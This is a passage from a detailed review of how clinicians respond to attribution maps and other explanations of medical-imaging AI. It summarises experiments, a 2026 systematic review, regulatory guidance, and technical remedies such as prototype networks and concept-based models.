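The doctors also rated, from 0 to 10, how well each map matched their own judgement. Among four examples in the paper, a map for a wrong prediction averaged 6.7, while a map for a correct one averaged 3.1. A doctor who accepted the prediction with the higher-rated map and rejected the other would have been wrong both times. Jin and colleagues think the maps didn't help because they lacked reasons and clinical features that a doctor could check.

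Many of the neurosurgeons had little interest in the maps. The researchers asked them before showing each map whether they wanted to see it, and 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans. They were more likely to want a map when they disagreed with the prediction, which is when a useful explanation would matter most.

### When more detail came with lower accuracy

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed advice about breast images over five stages. Seventeen were radiologists, and the rest were oncologists or had other roles in breast cancer diagnosis. At each stage, they classified ten images as healthy, benign or malignant. The first stage had no AI. The second added the software's diagnosis, the third added a probability for each diagnosis, and the fourth added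 an estimated tumour location. The fifth showed separate areas of low and high confidence for that location.

Clinicians were more accurate with every version of the software than without it. Their accuracy was about 74% when they saw only the diagnosis, and adding probabilities made almost no difference. Adding the location lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and accuracy with the most detailed version was 6.8 points lower than with the diagnosis alone. Both declines were statistically significant. Clinicians also took longer with the most detailed version and found it harder to understand.

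Tiredness may explain part of the decline, because every participant went through the stages in the same order. The analysis also pooled correct and wrong suggestions, so it cannot show whether the locations made clinicians follow bad advice or distracted them from good advice.

The locations were not attributions either, because they came from a separate network trained to outline tumours, not from the one that classified the image. An outline could be accurate even if the classifier had relied on something else. The experiment gives reason for caution about adding detail to a screen, but it provides little evidence about SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

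### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. It can lead a radiologist to report an abnormality that isn't there or to miss one that the software also missed. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations reduce this bias in mammography.

Researchers asked 92 radiologists to examine 15 mammograms and score each breast on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed a real AI was advising them, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made 8 of the 30 wrong. Radiologists gave the correct score 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

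One group saw only the suggestions, a second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open a heatmap and a chart of case attributes, such as the shape and margin of a mass. The groups' errors did not differ significantly. Radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they were available, but they consulted the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%.

Only three of the seven groups took part in this comparison of explanations, or about 40 of the 92 radiologists if the groups were about equal in size. The other four groups saw all the explanations and took part in a separate test of whether videos about AI's strengths and weaknesses would change their decisions.

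A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand, marking the areas most likely to look abnormal, so they were plausible by design and did not reflect any network's computation. The result suggests that a plausible map does not stop radiologists from following a wrong score. It does not show how they would respond to a faithful map that exposed an error by highlighting a metal token or an empty corner.

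*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tracked doctors' gaze to see whether they turn to explanations when advice seems dangerous. In a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient, 19 intensive-care physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a safe or unsafe recommendation from a fictional AI and could revise their doses. The screen also showed four explanations, one of which ranked the patient's features by importance.

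Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) against 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the increase was on the recommendation. The explanations received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Physicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they had looked at it.

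For each patient, the researchers showed the same explanations with the safe and the unsafe advice, so studying the explanations more closely would not have helped doctors much in telling the two apart. The study also had no group without explanations. It is therefore better evidence against relying on doctors' ratings of usefulness than against explanations themselves.

### A heatmap in the emergency department

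Experiments with simulated cases leave out the interruptions and time pressure of a hospital. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that two emergency departments in San Diego used for real patients early in the pandemic. The software showed each chest radiograph next to a coloured version, in which the colours indicated the probability of pneumonia at each point.

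Research assistants asked 45 physicians up to three questions about their experience with 202 radiographs. The physicians found the software easy to use in most cases. For 41 radiographs (20%), they said the software had contributed to their decisions. They most often mentioned treatment, tests and how long the patient stayed in the department, and only six answers mentioned the final diagnosis. Several physicians said the map had led them to order COVID-19 tests that came back positive.

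These answers show that some doctors used the map, but not whether they used it well. The researchers did not measure diagnostic accuracy, had no comparison group and let doctors decline to answer. The colours also came from a network trained to estimate pneumonia at each point of the image, so they showed the prediction itself rather than an attribution of a separate score.

The 2026 review by Ud Din and colleagues says that the physicians in this deployment saw Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses, and it presents this as real-world evidence that attribution maps have little effect. The original paper supports neither statement.

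### What the 2026 review found

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases for studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical-imaging AI. The search ran to November 17, 2025, and returned 9,305 records, or 5,687 without duplicates. The researchers screened these with an AI model's help and included 51 studies, 37 of which used attribution methods. Grad-CAM was the most common method, used in 20 studies.

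The reviewers judged risk of bias using a standard set of five quality criteria, then adjusted for sample size. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, and any with 10 to 19 as moderate at best. They rated 8 studies as low-risk, 13 as moderate and 31 as high-risk. These counts add up to 52, so at least one is wrong. The median study had ten participants.

The table shows how many studies reported a clearly positive effect among those that measured each outcome explicitly:

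| Outcome | Studies | Clearly positive |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Safety, including automation bias | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The two positive safety studies used special designs, one showing similar past cases and the other presenting arguments for and against a diagnosis. Of the other four, one found no effect, one was mixed and two were negative. The negative ones were the breast cancer experiment, which used a tumour outline instead of an attribution, and the study by Bergomi and colleagues, in which doctors accepted most predictions although half were wrong. SHAP did not prevent automation bias in that study, but the high acceptance rate alone does not show that explanations increased it.

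Ud Din and colleagues conclude that attribution maps often improve clinicians' opinion of a system but rarely improve their decisions in well-controlled studies. This conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. Only two of the eight low-risk studies, one of neurosurgeons and one on breast cancer, compared clinicians' decisions with and without added explanations, and only the neurosurgeons saw attributions. Of the other six, one tested 118 people who were not medical experts, and five asked clinicians for their opinions or tested whether they understood the output.

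Two experiments outside the review's 51 studies strengthen the conclusion. The review discusses the mammography experiment but excludes it because its explanations were made by hand, and it does not cite the 457-clinician experiment. A smaller study among the 51 also found that 16 orthopaedic doctors were no more accurate when they saw colour-coded saliency maps in addition to predictions.

### Why so many studies report a benefit

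Much of the favourable evidence consists of ratings. By the reviewers' count, in 21 of the 51 studies a few specialists inspected the explanations or clinicians gave their views, but nobody measured whether the explanations changed anyone's decisions. Clinicians can find a map clear and useful even if it never changes a diagnosis.

Some studies also credit the explanation with gains that came from the prediction. The review does this when it lists the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive effects of explanations on diagnostic performance, although 5.2 of those 6.0 points came before they saw a map. The count of 23 positive studies out of 34 therefore overstates what explanations add.

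The model's accuracy matters too. Researchers test models that are usually right, and anything that persuades doctors to agree with such a model tends to raise their average performance. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested for safety, so most would not have shown whether explanations also made wrong predictions more convincing.

Small samples make the results erratic. With ten participants, one or two unusually good readers can produce an apparent improvement, and researchers may be less likely to publish a small study that finds nothing. But small samples can hide real benefits too. The better experiments have shown that any average gain from the maps they tested is probably modest, but they have not ruled one out.

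### What the favourable studies can show

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2023) reports that four radiologists performed better with help from a system when sorting 200 cropped mammogram images into benign and malignant. They first read the images twice without help, six weeks apart, so the researchers could measure each reader's consistency and better distinguish improvement from ordinary variation. But all four worked at the same institute, and the images were already cropped to the lesion, so they didn't have to find it. The study can show that a system helped these readers with this narrow task, but it can't show that radiologists in general will benefit.

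In a larger study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. Each participant judged three examinations, first without help, then with heatmaps and then with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Both kinds of feedback improved accuracy, except when the AI was wrong and when students examined patients who had an abnormality.

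The exception covers many cases, because the AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. It had done well on its original test images but did poorly on these images from a hospital, so the study realistically tests what happens when a model moves to a new setting. Participants' trust in the AI fell over the course of the study. Because the heatmap came before the diagnosis, the study shows how a map affects an unaided reader but does not isolate what a map adds to a prediction.

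Better decisions in routine practice would be stronger evidence. Ud Din and colleagues cite a three-centre study in which doctors graded narrowed neck arteries more accurately with a system that included Grad-CAM maps. This result supports using the system, but it supports the maps themselves only to the extent that doctors did better with them than with the system's grades alone.

Other studies measure willingness to use AI. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), ten specialists from eight UK institutions staged lung cancers with a simulated AI. They were more willing to adopt the AI when it came with any of three types of explanation, including attributions, than when it came with none. They also said that explanations helped them confirm or challenge its advice. This result is useful to a hospital whose staff won't try an accurate system,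 but it does not show that the specialists challenged the right recommendations.

In a simulated study of lung nodules on CT scans, radiologists changed their estimate of the probability of cancer in 32 of 140 assessments after seeing the AI's output, raising it in 24 of them (*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, 2024). The type of output made no significant difference to their assessments, although their confidence mostly increased.

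Explanations may also help before a system reaches the clinic. Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, trained and tested a classifier on 30,020 CT images from 790 patients. They report 99% accuracy on test images and say that radiologists' feedback, together with explanations, improved the results. The 99% is the classifier's accuracy and doesn't show that radiologists find more cancers when they see an attribution map. The study fits better with the use of attributions to find faults during development.

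### What regulators ask for

Under the main rules and guidance in the US, the EU and the UK, clinicians should be able to interpret the software's output, but developers do not have to provide attribution maps. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so adding a heatmap to a radiograph classifier does not free it from oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

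The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI-based medical devices as high-risk if they need an independent assessment before sale. Developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias and disregard the output when necessary. The act mentions interpretation tools as one aid to oversight but does not prescribe a method. These requirements will apply to medical devices in August 2027 at the earliest.

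The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator have jointly published non-binding principles. In 2021, they advised developers to focus on how well the human and the AI perform together, not just on the model. In 2024, they advised developers to communicate how a device reaches its results when that information is available.

The evidence best supports the 2021 principle. The neurosurgeons' network was more accurate than the average neurosurgeon, yet its wrong predictions led some of them to abandon correct answers. Testing the network alone could not have revealed this. The case for telling clinicians about a model's accuracy and limits does not depend on heatmaps either. The neurosurgeons' trust in the network rose after they saw figures on its performance, and did not change significantly when they then used it with maps on 25 scans.

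The evidence does not support using attribution maps as a safeguard against wrong predictions. Developers who offer them as a safeguard should have to show that clinicians reject more of the model's errors with the maps than without them, and that they do not also reject more of its correct predictions.

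## What makes attributions easier to read, and at what price?

Clinicians were more willing to follow transfusion advice when the SHAP values came with a written clinical explanation, even though the scores were the same. Developers can also regroup the scores, retrain the network to give cleaner gradients, or score concepts and example images instead of pixels. Each of these methods changes more of the system than the one before, and the later ones require a different network.

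### Summing scores over regions

The simplest remedy is to add up the pixel scores in each region of the image. This takes almost no computation, and if the pixel scores are complete, the region sums are too. But positive and negative scores within a region can cancel.

Suppose an image has four pixels and the network computes S = 4x₁ − 4x₂ + x₃ + 0.5x₄. If every pixel has the value 1 and the baseline is 0, the pixel scores are 4, −4, 1 and 0.5. With x₁ and x₂ on the left and x₁ and x₃ at the top, the regions get these scores:

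| Region | Positive scores | Negative scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left half (x₁, x₂) | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Right half (x₃, x₄) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Top half (x₁, x₃) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Bottom half (x₂, x₄) | 0.5 | −4 | −3.5 |

The left half's attributions sum to 0, which is correct in the sense that setting both of its pixels to 0 leaves the output at 1.5. But the network is very sensitive to this half because it compares the two pixels, as an edge detector does. Darkening only x₂ would raise the output from 1.5 to 5.5. A map of region sums would hide this sensitivity by leaving the left half blank, so it is safer to show the positive and negative totals separately.

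The borders also matter. The image seems to contain no evidence against the class when it is split into left and right, but a lot when it is split into top and bottom. In a radiograph the borders should follow the anatomy, so a person or software has to outline the organs first, and mistakes in the outlines carry over into the sums.

### Mapping an ECG onto the heart

An electrocardiogram (ECG) usually has 12 traces, called leads, that record the heart's electrical activity from different directions, so an attribution map of an ECG has 12 rows of scores. CineECG uses the 12 leads to reconstruct the path of the electrical activity through the heart in three dimensions. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues, 2026) reduces the 12 rows of scores to one coloured line on a model of the heart.

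The researchers trained a network to tell normal from abnormal ECGs and computed attributions with several methods, of which integrated gradients worked best. They then added up the scores of all the leads at each moment:

Φₜ = Σₗ Φₗ,ₜ / maxₜ |Σₗ Φₗ,ₜ|

Φₗ,ₜ is the score of lead l at time t. The resulting score for time t, Φₜ, colours the point on the path that the electrical activity had reached at that time. The attribution therefore determines only when something important happened, and CineECG determines where. A coloured stretch in the left ventricle means only that the network relied on the signal during those milliseconds, although a cardiologist might think that the network had located a fault there.

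The division also hides how strong the evidence was, as scaling each Grad-CAM map to its own maximum does.

Two experts marked the important parts of 20 recordings, and the researchers used the Dice score to measure how well the attribution maps matched these marks. The score is twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the two areas. It was 0.47 for the ordinary 12-lead maps and 0.56 for the maps on the heart. A network trained directly on the CineECG path produced maps that scored only 0.49, and its accuracy was 79% instead of 83%.

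The improvement in Dice score from 0.47 to 0.56 is less certain than it looks. The experts marked the two displays separately, and the score depends on how much they marked. If they marked 40% of a recording, a map that highlighted the whole recording would score 0.57. The researchers also chose the best settings for each display using the same 20 recordings. Rank correlation, which needs no cut-off, rose only from 0.18 to 0.22.

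The heart maps matched the experts better when the network's diagnosis was wrong (0.57) than when it was right (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues consider this useful for debugging, but it also means that a cardiologist could not treat a plausible map as a sign of a correct diagnosis. The study does not show whether the maps help with diagnosis, because the experts did not use them to diagnose anyone.

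### Training the network for cleaner gradients

SmoothGrad cleans up the attribution map of a trained network, while adversarial training changes the network itself. Adversarial training searches for a tiny alteration to each training image that greatly increases the network's error, then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. The network becomes insensitive to small pixel changes, and its gradients tend to concentrate on fewer pixels.

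Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, explain why training can make maps more stable using a single unit that computes H(w·x), where w is its list of weights and H is a smooth function. The unit's gradient is H′(w·x) · w. For two similar images x and x′, the gradients differ by at most:

max |H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

H″ measures how quickly the slope of H changes. A unit with small weights and a gently curving H therefore gives similar maps for similar images. The bound does not cover the ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, so for most vision networks it is only an analogy and does not guarantee similar maps.

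The researchers combined adversarial training with a smoothing block near the start of the network. The block blurs each channel's grid of activations with a 3-by-3 filter, mixes the blurred channels and adds the result to the original activations.

Searching for a harmful alteration took 40 steps per image on two datasets and 20 on the third. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so training takes about 41 times as much computation as usual on the first two datasets and 21 times as much on the third. Computing a gradient map of the finished network takes about the same computation as it would for a network trained the usual way.

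The loss of accuracy is a more serious drawback. The table compares ordinary training with adversarial training plus smoothing. The faithfulness scores are for integrated gradients and come from ROAD, a deletion test that replaces deleted pixels with values estimated from their neighbours. Higher scores are better.

| Images | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial and smoothed | Faithfulness, ordinary | Faithfulness, adversarial and smoothed |
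|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 89.9% | 80.3% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 90.9% | 80.8% | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNette) | 96.3% | 66.6% | 0.33 | 0.38 |

On the larger photographs, the error rate rose from under 4% to 33%. The usual increase may be smaller, because the training may not have worked well on this dataset. The network still classified only 13.5% of deliberately altered photographs correctly.

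### Is a cleaner map a more faithful one?

The faithfulness scores in the table compare maps of different networks. A network that fails more easily when pixels are missing can get a higher deletion score even if its map is no better. Subtracting the effect of random deletion for each network, as in the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, would make the comparison fairer.

The stability results are mixed too. Adversarial training made the maps change less when the researchers added noise to an image, and smoothing helped further. But a second measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores, got worse with adversarial training, and smoothing only partly reversed this. This measure is hard to interpret because adversarial training is meant to keep the class scores from changing, and a smaller change in the scores raises the ratio even if the map changes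 just as much.

A map from the retrained network can be perfectly faithful to that network, but it does not explain the original one. If scattered dots showed that the original network relied on irrelevant pixels, retraining may have fixed a real fault. A hospital that switches to the retrained network gets cleaner maps but lower accuracy. If it keeps the original network and shows doctors maps from the retrained one, the maps explain a classifier it does not use.

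Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate gradient maps for 20 images of clothing and everyday objects on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision rose from 2.08 with ordinary training to 2.99 with adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Trust in the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08 and 3.14. In a direct comparison, 58% found the smoothed network's maps the easiest to understand.

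The students therefore placed more trust in a network that was about 10 percentage points less accurate on both sets of images. They had only the maps to go by, so a cleaner look is a risky basis for trust. They were not clinicians, and nobody tested whether the maps helped them predict the network's errors.

A less drastic approach adapts a network that already works. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) alternate between two steps. The first looks for the smallest set of pixels such that erasing all the others barely changes the output. The second adjusts the network so that erasing those other pixels changes the output even less, while keeping its predictions close to the original network's. They report that the adapted networks closely matched the originals and that the selected pixels matched regions known to be important.

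This method marks anything that helps predict the label as important, including shortcuts such as a metal token. If an uninformative logo affected the original network, the adaptation may remove that effect, and the new map would not show that it had existed.

### Attributing to concepts

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) extends LRP to show which hidden features contributed to a prediction and where in the image they came from. As in LRP, the backward pass starts from the class score. At a chosen hidden layer, CRP keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the relevance of all the others to 0, and continues down to the pixels.

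Suppose the pneumonia score is 2, and three channels in the hidden layer have relevances of 1.2, 0.9 and −0.1. Keeping only the second channel gives a pixel map that sums to 0.9 if the rules below that layer conserve relevance. The three channels' maps add up to the ordinary LRP map, so the method splits one map into several without changing the prediction.

A concept may also correspond to a direction, meaning a particular combination of channels. For LRP rules that amount to gradient times input, let a be the list of activations and g the signal that arrives from above. The total relevance is a·g, and the share of a direction v of length 1 is:

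R(v) = (a·v) · (v·g)

With a = (2, 1), g = (0.5, 0.2) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the total is 1.2 and the direction's share is 2 · 0.46 = 0.92. The backward pass continues with this share and leaves out the other 0.28.

The first backward pass gives the relevance of every channel, so the software can select the five most relevant and run one partial backward pass for each. This still takes far less computation than LIME or occluding every pixel. The faithfulness of the maps depends on the LRP rules, including how they handle negative contributions.

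A person usually names the concept by looking at the training images in which the channel was most relevant and deciding what they have in common. If most of them show ribs but some show tubes, the label "rib" will mislead a doctor whose patient has a tube. A developer can test the label by covering the ribs in an image and checking whether the channel's activation falls.

Evidence from clinicians is limited but encouraging for concept-based explanations. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which five gastroenterologists found these explanations, including CRP, more clinically relevant than gradient-based ones. They also cite three studies of prostate MRI. In one, seven radiologists graded lesions more accurately with interactive concept-based explanations. The other two, with ten radiologists each, found little value in attribution maps. The studies differed in design, so the type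 of explanation may not be the only reason their results differ.

### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. In the best-known design, ProtoPNet, each prototype is a list of numbers that corresponds to a patch of a real training image. The network measures how similar each part of the new image is to each prototype, keeps the highest similarity sₖ for prototype k, and computes the class score as a weighted sum:

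S = Σₖ wₖ · sₖ

If two pneumonia prototypes have similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 and weights of 2 and 1, they contribute 1.8 and 0.2 to the score. The software can show the doctor the matching patches side by side with these contributions.

The sum is exact, but a deep network still computes the similarities. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, warn that a patch's features can depend on pixels outside the displayed box, so two patches may match for a reason the doctor cannot see. Prototypes can also represent shortcuts such as text markers. Developers can remove those prototypes or penalise the network for using healthy areas, but the penalty requires experts to mark the relevant areas in the training images.

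Few researchers have checked whether explanations based on image parts or whole cases are faithful. Of 101 methodologically important papers that Le and colleagues analysed, 26 offered such explanations, and only 4 of those tested their faithfulness.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested a prototype-based network with nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics. The participants estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first without the network, then with its estimate, and finally with its estimate and up to four matching prototypes with heatmaps.

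| Help available | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 23.5 days |
| Network's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |
| Network alone | 9.4 days |

The estimate reduced the error significantly (p = 0.008), but adding the explanation did not reduce it significantly further (p = 0.6). That test treated the two stages as separate groups of people. Comparing each participant's error in the two stages gives an average reduction of 1.4 days, with a 95% interval from an increase of 1.7 days to a reduction of 4.5. The explanations may therefore have reduced the error by a few days or increased it slightly. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the reduction.

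The effect varied widely between participants. With the explanations, six improved, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, one of them by 4.6 days. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including experience, predicted who would benefit. One participant complained that the heatmaps and boxes often "bore no relationship to the test image". After the study, participants were less comfortable using such software in their own practice (3.5 out of 5, down from 4.3).

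The task was unfamiliar because sonographers normally measure the head and do not judge its age by eye. The explanations were also incomplete, since the four displayed prototypes accounted for only 80% of the network's reasoning on average, even after Nicolson and colleagues removed weak connections. Without this pruning, they would have accounted for 42%. The design also required the network to choose among 13 age ranges, most of them about two weeks wide. Even if it always chose the right range, reporting the middle of a two-week range would give an average error of about 3.5 days.

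In a smaller study that Ud Din and colleagues summarise, prototypes and concept scores made six clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions.

### Language models with built-in concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained language models to use named concepts from the start. Before the model computes the scores of possible tokens, a concept module divides its internal representation into contributions from concepts and a remainder. The score of token y is:

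S(y) = Σ꜀ φ꜀(y) + ρ(y)

φ꜀(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the part that no concept explains. If a token has a score of 5 and the concepts contribute 4, the remainder is 1. The division is exact because the model computes the score this way, but it does not explain how the earlier layers arrived at each concept.

Occlusion is also more reliable with these models. The main model, Steerling-8B, was trained to fill in hidden tokens, so an input with a hidden token resembles its training data.

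The concept module accounts for 4% of the parameters in the 8-billion-parameter model, and Madsen and colleagues expect this share to fall below 1% in the largest models. They trained models with and without concept modules over a thousandfold range of computation, and found a small penalty that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much training computation.

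The larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the unexplained remainder. This is evidence against the idea that explanations must get worse as models grow, at least for models designed this way. But these measurements were automatic and do not show that people understood the larger models better.

The concept names came from another language model, which labelled text with about 14 million different tags. Software then grouped and filtered these into 33,732 concepts. Nine people checked whether the concepts made sense by looking at the words most strongly associated with 100 of them. They recognised a clear concept in 55% of their responses, were unsure in 27%, and found the words incoherent in 17%. In a second test covering 34 concepts, the model's names fitted the words about as well as names that people had written.

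A name that fits a group of words can still be a poor description of what the model computes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. The concept's contribution to the score would be correct, but its name would leave out gender as part of the reason for the score.

### Costs and evidence compared

| Remedy | Extra computation | Evidence of faithfulness | Evidence of benefit to experts |
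|---|---|---|---|
| Summing over regions or leads | Almost none once the scores exist | Plain sums stay complete, but opposite signs can cancel | Slightly better match with two experts on 20 ECGs, no test of decisions |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | 21 to 41 times the training, almost none per map | Mixed deletion scores from networks that are hard to compare | Higher ratings from 65 graduate students, none of them tested as clinicians |
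| Concept relevance propagation | One partial backward pass per concept | Depends on the LRP rules and on a correct name | Preference among five gastroenterologists for concept-based explanations |
| Prototype networks | Training a new network, little per image | Exact weighted sum of similarities, tested for faithfulness in 4 of 26 papers | No significant gain for ten clinicians beyond the prediction |
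| Language models with concept modules | Training a new model, 4% of parameters at 8 billion | Exact division of the score, but names may be incomplete | Names tested with annotators, no test of expert decisions |
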